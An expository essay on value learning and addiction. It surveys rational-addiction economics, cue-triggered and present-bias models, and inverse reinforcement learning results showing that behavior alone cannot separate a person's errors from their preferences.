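Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the prediction about prices in 1994, using cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985. They found that sales were lower when prices were going to be higher the following year. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi identified several problems with this test. Smokers could rarely have known about the price rises a year ahead, since states enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 that far in advance. Sales also differ from smoking because people stock up. When California announced a tax rise of 25 cents a pack for January 1989, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December. If states where smoking was already declining tended to raise their taxes, future prices would also be correlated with current smoking even if no smoker looked ahead.

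Gruber and Köszegi instead looked at the months after a state enacted a tax rise but before it took effect. To measure smoking rather than sales, they used birth records, which include how much each mother smoked and provided about four million observations a year. Mothers smoked less once a rise became law, even though cigarettes still cost the same. The estimated elasticity was −0.18, so an announced 10 percent price rise cut smoking by about 1.8 percent before it took effect.

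More recent work has weakened this result. In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) studied 150 state tax changes between 1989 and 2009, also using birth records. Around the time of a tax rise, states spent more on antismoking programs and restricted smoking in more places, newspapers covered smoking more, and the tobacco industry gave more money to politicians. Gruber and Köszegi had allowed for smoking restrictions and checked Boston newspapers for extra antismoking advertising around two Massachusetts tax rises, but had not measured all of these changes. When Rees-Jones and Rozema controlled for them, the estimated response to the tax itself fell by roughly half, and they no longer found a response to the announcement. They conclude that a convincing test is hard to construct when so much else changes at the same time, not that smokers ignore future prices.

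Smokers also differ in how far ahead they look. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* makes separate estimates by age and education and finds that younger and less educated people behave much more myopically than others. A learner that assumed everyone had the same foresight would misjudge what many smokers want.

### A present-biased smoker who fits the same data

A smoker can look ahead and still fail to stick to a plan. Gruber and Köszegi showed this by adding present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. Like the smoker in the original model, the present-biased smoker cuts down when a tax rise is coming. The two models' predictions were so similar that Gruber and Köszegi could not tell the models apart with their data.

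The models nevertheless imply very different policies. If smokers are rational, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm smoking does to others. If they are present-biased, it should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that a pack costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, around 100 times the usual estimates of its cost to others. They concluded that even a modest present bias would make the best tax at least a dollar a pack higher than in the rational model.

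By Gruber and Köszegi's numbers, a smoker who took full account of the harm would buy a pack only if it was worth about $30 more to them than its price. Their present-biased smoker multiplies future harm by 0.9, and so counts about $27 of the $30 and neglects about $3. (The best tax is below $3 because a smoker who foresees their own bias already holds back a little.) A learner that adopted this model would therefore still infer that the smoker values cigarettes highly, though not quite as highly as their behavior suggests. To infer that the smoker would rather not smoke at all, it would have to assume a much stronger bias or another kind of error, such as a cue that triggers smoking whatever the person prefers.

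Gruber and Köszegi think present bias is the more realistic assumption. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of the ones who expected to have quit were still smoking, as were 72 percent of the ones who expected to continue. The average adult smoker tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy can describe these attempts as experiments. Gruber and Köszegi admit this is possible, but they doubt smokers would learn so slowly. They also note that smokers use penalties to restrain themselves, which a rational addict would have no reason to do.

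*A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002) describes the evidence as at least as consistent with present bias as with rational addiction, and perhaps more so, but does not claim to prove that smokers are present-biased. Gruber and Mullainathan explain in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* why this matters for judging welfare. Economists usually judge whether a policy helps people by interpreting their response to it through a model. With smoking, two models fit the behavior equally well but disagree about whether a tax leaves smokers better or worse off. A value learner deciding whether to buy someone cigarettes or discourage them from smoking would face the same difficulty.

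### Is milk addictive?

Another problem with the usual statistical test of rational addiction is that it can make ordinary groceries look addictive. When Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the test to groceries in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

The test estimates this year's consumption from last year's and next year's. If next year's consumption helps explain this year's, researchers take that as a sign that people plan ahead. But milk consumption changes slowly, so next year's figure will resemble this year's even if nobody plans ahead. Auld and Grootendorst's simulations showed that false positives were likely when consumption of any good changed slowly, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

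In *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2021) defend the theory of rational addiction and argue that the problem is the equation usually used to test it. Any optimal plan must satisfy that equation, but so do infinitely many other paths, on which consumption explodes. Dragone and Raggi instead estimated the optimal path directly from past consumption and from past, current and future prices, leaving out future consumption. In simulations, their test found no addiction when consumption was merely persistent. When they applied it to Auld and Grootendorst's Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges no longer appeared rationally addictive, but cigarettes still did.

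This answers the objection that no test can tell rational addiction from slowly changing habits, but it gives less support to the claim that smokers are doing what they want. Under the new test, a response to future prices in either direction counts as foresight. Stocking up before a price rise would therefore qualify, and cigarettes last much longer than milk. Dragone and Raggi also accept that there is no clear empirical way to tell Gruber and Köszegi's present-biased smoker from a rational one.

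### Objections to the theory itself

The philosopher Jon Elster argues that theories in Becker's framework treat preferences incoherently and do not fit the ambivalence that many addicts show. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person has one consistent ranking of all the lives open to them. Someone who buys a pack of cigarettes, throws it away and goes out for another an hour later doesn't seem to have such a ranking. Becker and Murphy knew of theories in which different personalities compete for control of an addict's behavior, but they rejected them in favor of a single consistent plan.

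The economist Ole Rogeberg is harsher in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). He uses rational addiction as an example of a theory that economists treat as a possible explanation of behavior and a guide to welfare despite "wildly inaccurate assumptions selectively justified by ad hoc stories". In its original form, the theory assumes full certainty and perfect information, which, taken literally, means that a fifteen-year-old who accepts a first cigarette has already worked out how much they will smoke at fifty.

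Rogeberg also considers the theory unfalsifiable. Becker and Murphy's weak concept of rationality counts people as rational even if they discount the future so steeply that they ignore it. This makes it hard to think of a habit that their model could not accommodate. But the prediction about announced price rises could have failed, and critics and defenders have argued for decades over whether it did.

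Defenders do not have to claim that the assumptions are literally true. Becker and Murphy say they do not expect to explain every peculiarity of every addiction, and they defend the theory by the range of behavior it explains and predicts. Defenders can also drop the assumption of certainty without giving up rationality. A person who knows that some people get hooked and others don't might reasonably take the chance, get hooked, and regret it as they would any other lost bet.

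A survey of researchers who had published on rational addiction suggests that few of them take the theory as a literal description of addicts. Of those who responded, 73 percent thought it enriched consumer theory, and 56 percent thought it offered relevant insights into welfare and public policy. Only 44 percent thought it was useful for predicting total consumption, and 27 percent thought it provided evidence that addictions are a series of rational choices that maximize the person's welfare. A value learner that buys cigarettes for someone because they smoke relies on this last claim, though an economist can forecast tax revenue without it.

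### What a learner using this model would infer

A value learner that used Becker and Murphy's theory as its rationality model would infer that the smoker prefers to go on smoking, given how much they have already smoked and how unpleasant stopping would be. So it would keep ordering cigarettes. It might also order nicotine patches, since a rational addict may be looking for a less unpleasant way to quit and would lose nothing by having the option. But it wouldn't hide the cigarettes, because in this model taking an option away from someone never helps them.

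The learner would also distinguish between wanting to smoke and being glad to be addicted. For a harmful good, Becker and Murphy's model implies that a person is better off with a smaller stock, so even a contented smoker would accept a free treatment that erased it. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who refuses a perfect treatment. If that treatment would have erased his stock for free, his refusal would suggest that he is misinformed or that the model does not describe him, rather than prove that he wants to smoke.

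None of this requires the learner to infer hedonism, because utility in this model ranks options rather than measuring pleasure. The theory applies equally to people addicted to work, religion or jogging. In one of its examples, a person who drinks after a bereavement maximizes utility while being unhappy.

Foddy and Savulescu's account comes closer to hedonism because it holds that addicts take drugs for pleasure. A learner built on it would give pleasure a large weight in explaining drug use, but it would have no reason to set the other weights close to zero, because Foddy and Savulescu are uncertain what else an addict values. Savulescu also traces a wide range of habits to a single reward system, which the learner might treat as evidence of one common motive. But he concedes that addicts can come to want a drug rather than like it, so what those habits share may not be pleasure.

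## The view that addictive behavior is error a learner can model

In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers never smoke by mistake. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, instead propose a theory with three premises: addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, past use sensitizes them to cues that trigger more mistaken use, and they understand this about themselves and try to manage it. A value learner with a good enough model of such mistakes could discount them and infer the person's preferences from the rest of their behavior.

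### Cues that override choice

In this theory, a person is always in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode they weigh their options correctly, including the risk that a cue will later trigger the hot mode. In the hot mode they use the drug regardless of their preferences. The smell of coffee or the sight of a friend lighting up can switch a smoker into the hot mode, and the more they have smoked, the more likely this is. They can reduce the risk by staying out of bars or entering a treatment program.

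Some smoking is still deliberate, since a person in the cold mode may decide that a cigarette is worth it. But only cold-mode choices reveal the person's preferences. Because the person has a single set of preferences, Bernheim and Rangel have what they call a clear welfare standard, by which a policy helps if it leaves the person better off according to those preferences. Present bias by itself provides no such standard, because someone has to decide whether to count the person's earlier preference for quitting or their current preference for a cigarette.

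The two kinds of error also call for different help. A higher tax makes Gruber and Köszegi's present-biased smoker cut down. Someone in the hot mode pays the tax and smokes anyway, so the tax can help only by giving them more reason to avoid cues beforehand. Removing the cigarettes from the house could help this person, whereas removing an option never helps in Becker and Murphy's model.

### Refitting the smoker

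Noisy rationality gave the person who smokes on 90 of 100 occasions a preference for smoking of +2.20. To allow for cues, let h be the share of occasions on which a cue forces the person to smoke, and let p be the probability that they smoke when they are free to choose:

P(smoke) = h + (1 − h) × p

If h is 0.88, cues account for 88 of the 90 cigarettes. The person was free to choose on the other 12 occasions and smoked on two of them, so p is about 0.167. With β at 1 as before, the value difference is

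V(smoke) − V(abstain) = ln(0.167 / 0.833) ≈ −1.61

The same data now imply that the person would rather not smoke. Other values of h give other answers:

| Occasions on which a cue forces smoking | Smoking rate on the other occasions | Inferred V(smoke) − V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 50% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 88% | 17% | −1.61 |
| 89% | 9% | −2.30 |

Every row fits the 90 cigarettes equally well, so a learner that records only whether the person smoked can't estimate h, however long it watches. A no-free-lunch theorem extends this problem to behavior in general. Even if the learner knew that h was 0.88, it would have only about 12 free choices to learn from, too few to rule out a slight preference for smoking. After 10,000 occasions, a 95 percent interval for the preference would run from about −2.0 to −1.3.

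The learner could do better if it also recorded the cues. Suppose the person smoked on all 88 occasions when there was coffee on the table and on two of the 12 when there wasn't. The theory predicts this pattern, but someone who enjoys a cigarette more with coffee would produce much the same one. The third premise helps to tell the two people apart, because only the person the theory describes has a reason to give up coffee while trying to quit.

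Savulescu's report of addicts who stayed clean for $100 is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the theory, because someone in the hot mode should ignore $100 just as they ignore the price of the drug. An addict could still earn the money by avoiding cues in advance. But if payments keep addicts clean even when the drug is within reach, it would be more accurate to model a cue as creating a strong impulse that a large enough reward can outweigh.

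### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

A learner can infer the size of the error instead of fixing it in advance. Evans and colleagues treat a person's preferences, beliefs and biases as unknowns and infer them all together. Their simulated people choose between restaurants. Their choices are noisy, and they discount hyperbolically, multiplying a payoff d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the steepness and can differ from person to person. Each restaurant has one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and regrettable afterward.

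Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, while a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 4 and then 8. The cafe is better overall, with a total of 12 compared with 6 for the donut. With k at 1, a diner five steps from the donut store and seven from the cafe values the donut at about 1.10 and the cafe at about 1.39, so they set out for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, they value the donut at 8 and the cafe, still two steps away, at only about 3.33.

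Alice, the naive diner, gives in at that point, while Beth, the sophisticated one, compares routes before she sets out. With these numbers, if avoiding the donut store added two steps, the cafe would still be worth about 1.13 to Beth, slightly more than the donut, so she would take the detour. If it added four steps, the cafe would be worth only about 0.95, and she would choose the donut.

To work backward from behavior, the learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate and noise, along with whether the person discounts at all and is naive or sophisticated. It starts by treating the allowed values of each as equally likely, then raises the probability of the combinations that best explain the observed path. From Alice's path it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, since she set out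 for it, but not much more, since she gave in. Her lapse therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the difference, which a direct walk to the cafe would not have done.

Beth's choice of route also depends on her beliefs. If there is a closed noodle shop along the way, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The learner keeps both explanations until it has evidence about what she knew.

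In the most relevant example for addiction, a diner eats at a donut store in two episodes out of three and takes a detour to the cafe in the third. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe, and a higher one if its prior gives less weight to very erratic behavior. The detour makes little sense for someone who prefers donuts, while a tempted person might eat the two donut meals despite preferring the cafe. A version of the model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts.

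Fifty people judged the same three episodes, and 27 of them (54 percent) thought the diner preferred the cafe. An even split is within the reported margin of 7 points, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a wider margin of about 14. The result is weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the cafe, but fairly good evidence that many of them do more than count meals, since counting would have led nearly everyone to say donuts.

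In two other experiments, people explained single paths. In the first, 120 people had already seen the diner choose the cafe twice, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people had no such history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and their explanations included the model's three highest-scoring ones for each path. The results suggest that people need some evidence of what a person wanted beforehand to call a choice a lapse.

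These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They don't show that it can correctly infer what someone wants, because the diner was a drawing on a grid and had no true preference for the judges to get right. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgment as a priority for further work, along with more realistic settings.

Present bias can also reverse the inference about the smoker, but only if the later harm is assumed to be large. Suppose a cigarette has an immediate payoff P and later harm H, and the smoker counts the harm at 0.75 of its value, the average factor that Cheung and colleagues estimated for rewards other than money. Smoking on 90 percent of occasions then implies that P − 0.75H is 2.20. The smoker's preference in advance, P − H, is therefore 2.20 − 0.25H, which is negative only if H is above 8.8, four times the original estimate.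 A doctor could tell the learner how many years smoking is likely to take off the smoker's life, but the learner would still have to find out how much this person cares about those years.

### Two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models the conflict as between two sets of rewards that a person holds at the same time. For a dieter's fast, automatic system 1, a donut is worth 1 and a kale smoothie 0. For the slower, deliberate system 2, the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1. The dieter acts on system 2's rewards minus a penalty for self-control, which is ψ (psi) times the system 1 reward given up.

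Choosing the donut gives −1 and choosing kale gives 1 − ψ, so the dieter eats the donut if ψ is above 2. If they choose today what to eat tomorrow, the penalty for self-control shrinks because system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulations (0.6 per step for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2), the threshold rises to 3.3. A dieter with ψ at 3 would therefore eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

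He then simulated such dieters on a grid with a donut in one place and kale in another. Dieters who started near the donut ate it, and those who started farther away walked around it to reach the kale. A learner that assumed rational planning inferred that the dieters liked donuts, even with plenty of data and the correct discount factors. It would have been wrong about whether a dieter would prefer a donut or nothing. A learner with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 favored donuts.

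Smaller mistakes in the error model had mixed effects. Peysakhovich simulated two kinds of dieter, who differed in whether system 1's rewards accounted for the self-control they would exercise later. When the model assumed that system 1 ignored later self-control but the dieter's system 1 accounted for it, the model led to the wrong conclusion, as the rational model had. The reverse mismatch still put the preferences in the right order.

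All of this assumes that system 2's rewards are the dieter's true preferences. Peysakhovich acknowledges this assumption and sees an advantage in it, because it gives the model a consistent standard of welfare. But someone who thinks the dieter is too strict with themselves could fit the same model and treat system 1's rewards as the true preferences. The fitted model would show that the two systems conflict, but the learner would still need a reason to favor one.

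### When errors help and when they mislead

A person's errors can help a learner infer their goals if the learner models the errors correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting and excessive optimism. In small random environments, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses could make a person's goals easier to infer than perfectly rational behavior did, provided the learner knew the exact error.

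Their driving simulation shows why. Each driver had one of four sets of goals, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way whatever their goals, so the learner found out almost nothing about those goals. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four sets. Similarly, Alice's lapse was informative because whether she gave in depended on how much she valued each meal.

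The results were much worse when the learner assumed noisy rationality and the person had some other bias. Chan and colleagues found that such a learner could do worse than one that ignored the behavior and kept its initial guesses. In one grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider when planning. The learner infers that the better reward can't be worth much more to them. It could make the same mistake with a smoker who gives little thought to their health at seventy, by inferring that they don't value that health much.

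More encouragingly, the learner often did much better when it assumed the right kind of error but the wrong amount than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness than assuming none. But this may not be enough for the smoker. If cues force smoking on 88 percent of occasions and the learner assumes 50 percent, its estimate falls from +2.20 to +1.39. This is closer to the true value of −1.61, but it is positive, so the learner still buys the cigarettes.

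Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's true reward function. If they had scored the learner against people's own reports of what they wanted, they would have needed to know how much bias had affected those reports too. Simulation avoids this problem because the researchers specify what the simulated person wants, but what a real smoker wants is the point in dispute.

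### Fitting error models to real people

Researchers have started to fit models of this kind to human data. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead. The new model combines several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, in a mix that depends on the situation. In episodes not used to fit it, the model predicted people's next action correctly 64.7 percent of the time on the road-crossing task, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard method. On the highway task, its accuracy was 71.8 percent, compared with 62.9 percent.

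The model's estimates of how far ahead people planned also correlated with how anxious or impulsive they said they were, so the estimates probably capture real differences between people. But Kim and colleagues found that the model's reward function was consistent with the one the standard method had learned. It predicted people better because it described their planning better, not because it inferred different goals. The tasks also had scores that rewarded progress or speed, so there was little reason to doubt what the players were trying to do, whereas a similar study of smokers would have no score to indicate their goals.

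*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) focuses on attention. A driver who fails to slow down for a cyclist may not have seen the cyclist, but a learner that assumes all errors are random could infer that the driver doesn't care about the cyclist's safety. Attention could matter for addiction too, since a smoker trying to quit may notice every open pack of cigarettes in the room.

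Other researchers have asked when such inferences can succeed. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, give conditions under which an automated investment adviser could recover both a client's utility and a flexible pattern of discounting. But the adviser must see the client's optimal policy, and a smoker who keeps breaking their own plans doesn't show one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who choose badly at first and improve with experience, and it proves guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for others. This model suits a newcomer finding the best route to work, but a smoker who has repeatedly failed to quit for ten years isn't improving in the way the guarantees require.

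### Errors that nobody listed

A learner can find only the kinds of error that its designer has included. Evans and colleagues' model allows for false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and noise, but has no hot mode, in which cues override a person's preferences. If it observed someone who smoked mostly in response to cues, it would have to explain the smoking by some mix of impatience, mistaken beliefs and a large immediate payoff. A designer could easily label that payoff "pleasure". Errors the model leaves out would then add to the apparent evidence for hedonism, even though the learner was built to allow for some human errors.

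Correcting for the listed errors may also leave the smoker with a strong taste for smoking. Suppose the later harm of a cigarette, H, is 10. Without any correction, the immediate payoff must be 12.2 to produce a smoking rate of 90 percent. With the present bias used above, it is 9.7, and if cues force 88 percent of the smoking, it is about 8.4. In both corrected cases the smoker would rather abstain, but the immediate payoff of each cigarette is still large. The correction counts against hedonism mainly because it shows that health matters more to the smoker than the immediate payoff does.

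The learner should also be cautious about acting on what it finds. At a probability of 0.59, hiding the donuts has the higher expected value only if the harm of wrongly hiding them is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of rightly hiding them. A few more observations might settle the question for a diner who fits the model, but not for a smoker whose cues are not recorded.

### How much error to allow

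A learner that is too ready to find error could dismiss any pleasure as a mistake. For example, a retired man might do the crossword on 90 mornings out of 100. If the learner assumes that the sight of the newspaper forces him to do it on 88 of them, the calculation is the same as the smoker's. The learner would conclude that he would rather not do crosswords and, if it acted on this, would cancel his newspaper.

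The usual lists of errors make this more likely because they focus on errors such as present bias, short-sightedness and cue-triggered use, which all lead people to take too much of what is pleasant now. People also make the opposite mistake, such as working through every vacation and regretting it at sixty. A learner that modeled only errors of indulgence would treat such a person's evenings with friends as mistakes and their overtime as evidence of what they value. It would avoid inferring hedonism by underestimating how much people value enjoying themselves.

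The designer therefore needs a reason to apply the cue model to cigarettes but not to crosswords. Bernheim and Rangel base their premises on evidence from psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice, which a learner could not get by observing how much someone smokes. Because that evidence is about addiction, it gives a household assistant much less guidance about someone who eats ice cream most evenings and occasionally says they shouldn't.

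## The view that behavior alone cannot separate error from preference

Many combinations of cues and preferences could produce a smoking rate of 90 percent. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that the same ambiguity affects all behavior. A learner cannot work out what a person wants from behavior alone, however much it observes. It also needs assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and it cannot get those from its observations.

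### Any reward function fits

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, and it turns a reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behavior if together they produce exactly the policy the person follows.

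The proof assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation would add no information. One possible planner ignores the reward function it is given and outputs that policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with the policy when paired with this planner.

Take a woman who injects heroin every evening. Three of the pairs that Mindermann and Armstrong construct would describe her as follows:

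| How she acts on her wants | What she wants | What a system serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Whatever she does, including injecting heroin | Supply the heroin |
| She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she does; she hates heroin | Take away the heroin, and also her dinner and her phone calls to her sister |
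| She follows a fixed rule and ignores her wants | Nothing, since every outcome is worth zero to her | Anything at all |

All three predict every injection and every phone call. Hardly anyone would accept the second or third as an account of her whole life. Many people would find it most believable that she acts sensibly on most of her wants but injects heroin against her wishes. This account is another compatible pair, and nothing in her behavior singles it out.

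For the same reason, behavior alone could neither force a learner to infer hedonism nor rule it out. If someone studies for years and gets up at night to feed a baby, a learner could explain that behavior by pairing a desire for nothing but pleasure with a planner that is very bad at achieving it. It could also explain a heavy drinker's behavior by pairing complete indifference to pleasure with a different planner.

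The ambiguity between error and preference can remain no matter how many environments the learner observes. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change what the person should do. Others disappear if the learner can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

This ambiguity can also lead the learner to do harm. The regret of a plan is how far it falls short of the best plan available. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, proves that whatever plan the learner follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The argument compares a reward function with its exact opposite. Suppose the best thing the learner could do for the woman is worth 10 to her and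 the worst is worth −10, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. A plan worth 4 falls short by 6. If her real reward function is the opposite one, the same plan is worth −4 and falls short by 14. The two shortfalls add up to 20 for any plan, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. Both reward functions fit her behavior, so observing her cannot lower this bound.

The bound covers every reward function, including absurd ones, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a sensibly designed learner would do. It does show how much depends on the assumptions a designer uses to exclude the absurd ones.

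### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Doing so often lets learners get around results like Mindermann and Armstrong's, known as no-free-lunch theorems, but it does not let them separate error from preference using behavior alone.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy. Because this adds only one step, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table are barely more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest possible explanations. The first, for example, requires the policy, an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and an instruction to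 pick the highest reward.

A value learner also cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite by preferring simplicity. Any sensible pair of planner and reward function has a counterpart in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before it plans. The counterpart produces the same behavior, and its program is hardly any longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong also think the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias in every situation. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include that difference and also settle questions on which people's judgments vary. For example, Americans and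 Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

This last step is a conjecture. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair as a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that a reasonable language would not do this, although there is no settled definition of "reasonable". Even if the sensible pair were short, the learner would still have to choose between it and its opposite.

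The theorem also helps explain why Evans and colleagues' model could infer sensible preferences from paths to a donut store. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that the model allowed for only six planners, none of them anti-rational. They do not count this as a flaw, because a learner needs some such restriction to infer anything.

### When the learner already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that a learner can be unable to work out what a person ought to do even when its designer knows from psychology exactly which bias people have.

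Skalse and Abate illustrate the bias with a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30. These come one step apart, in that order, and a payoff t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats the 0 from going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person therefore joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. Exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a payoff by the same proportion, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

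Suppose a learner knows a person's discount curve, the amount of noise in their choices, which of these three types they are, and everything they would do in a given environment. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function the person might have, another produces the same behavior but implies a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. This holds in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, provided the person discounts the next step by a different amount than the exponential discounter does.

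The present-biased smoker's smoking rate determines only the immediate payoff minus 0.75 times the later harm, which equals 2.20. A payoff of 5.2 with a harm of 4 fits this value, and so does a payoff of 17.2 with a harm of 20. If the harm is counted in full, smoking is worth 1.2 more than abstaining in the first case and 2.8 less in the second. A learner that copied the smoker's discounting would act the same way in both cases, but one designed to correct the present bias would need information that distinguishes them.

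More varied choices could help the learner tell the two cases apart. If asked to make a binding choice a day ahead, the smoker would choose the cigarette about 71 percent of the time in the first case and 11 percent in the second. But this difference separates the cases only if choosing in advance has no value of its own. In Skalse and Abate's setup, a reward function can give value to any act, including making a resolution, so the ambiguity remains unless the designer rules out rewards for choosing in advance.

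Their theorem shows that a misleading reward function always exists, but not that it is plausible. A learner with good evidence about the harm of smoking could reject many of the alternative reward functions, but that evidence would have to come from somewhere other than the smoker's choices.

### What economists assume when they call a choice a mistake

Economists reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics of planners. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices cannot reveal well-being even if people are perfectly rational, because well-being may depend on the options a person has as well as the one they choose. In their extreme example, a woman always chooses cake over a painful early death. She might still be happiest if death were unavoidable, and no choice she made could show otherwise. Everyone assumes that she wouldn't be,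 but they base this on common sense rather than on her choices.

Their more realistic example is a person who eats candy whenever it is in the house and would be happier with only apples there. This person might never get rid of the candy because that would mean admitting that they are too weak to resist it. They are rational, but in simple settings they behave exactly like someone who keeps the candy because they wrongly believe they will resist it. A learner would also struggle to tell whether a smoker who never asks it to stop buying cigarettes is rational or mistaken.

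Kőszegi and Rabin propose that economists keep using choices, but start with those where people's preferences are obvious. Economists can use these choices to find out what people believe, then use those beliefs to interpret choices where preferences are less obvious. Suppose a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet on the next flip that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she must think tails is now more likely than heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

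After three more heads, she prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must like oranges more. Her choices reveal this preference even though her mistake may leave her with apples.

Someone who insists that the woman is rational could say she simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that some rational model can always reproduce the same behavior and even the same conclusions about welfare. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because that explanation is more psychologically realistic and predicts her choices in new situations. These are good reasons, but they depend on knowledge of psychology that her choices alone don't provide.

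In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) are more reluctant to overrule people. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When choices conflict, as when someone chooses abstinence in advance and a cigarette at the time, their criterion gives no ranking. They note that some people trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel think patterns of choice cannot settle which choice should count. Asking the person does not settle it either, because the answer is another choice made at a particular time.

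They would set aside a choice only if outside evidence suggests that the person misunderstood the options. For example, a man chooses one option when he hears a description and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, the first choice is the better guide. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under suspect conditions like these and conflicts with the person's choices under better ones. For addiction, they cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when familiar cues are present.

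Discarding the choices made with coffee on the table, when the smoker always lit up, would leave only the 12 occasions without coffee. But the two cigarettes smoked on those occasions would still prevent Bernheim and Rangel's criterion from ranking abstinence above smoking. The learner would need a reason to discard those as well, or would have to assume that they were random errors. Bernheim and Rangel's method overrules people's choices less often than a fitted error model does, but it often yields no recommendation.

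### Whether there is a true preference to recover

These approaches usually assume that a person has a definite preference underneath the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that behavioral economists implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes all the person's mistakes. They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent's mind works or why it would have consistent preferences about everything.

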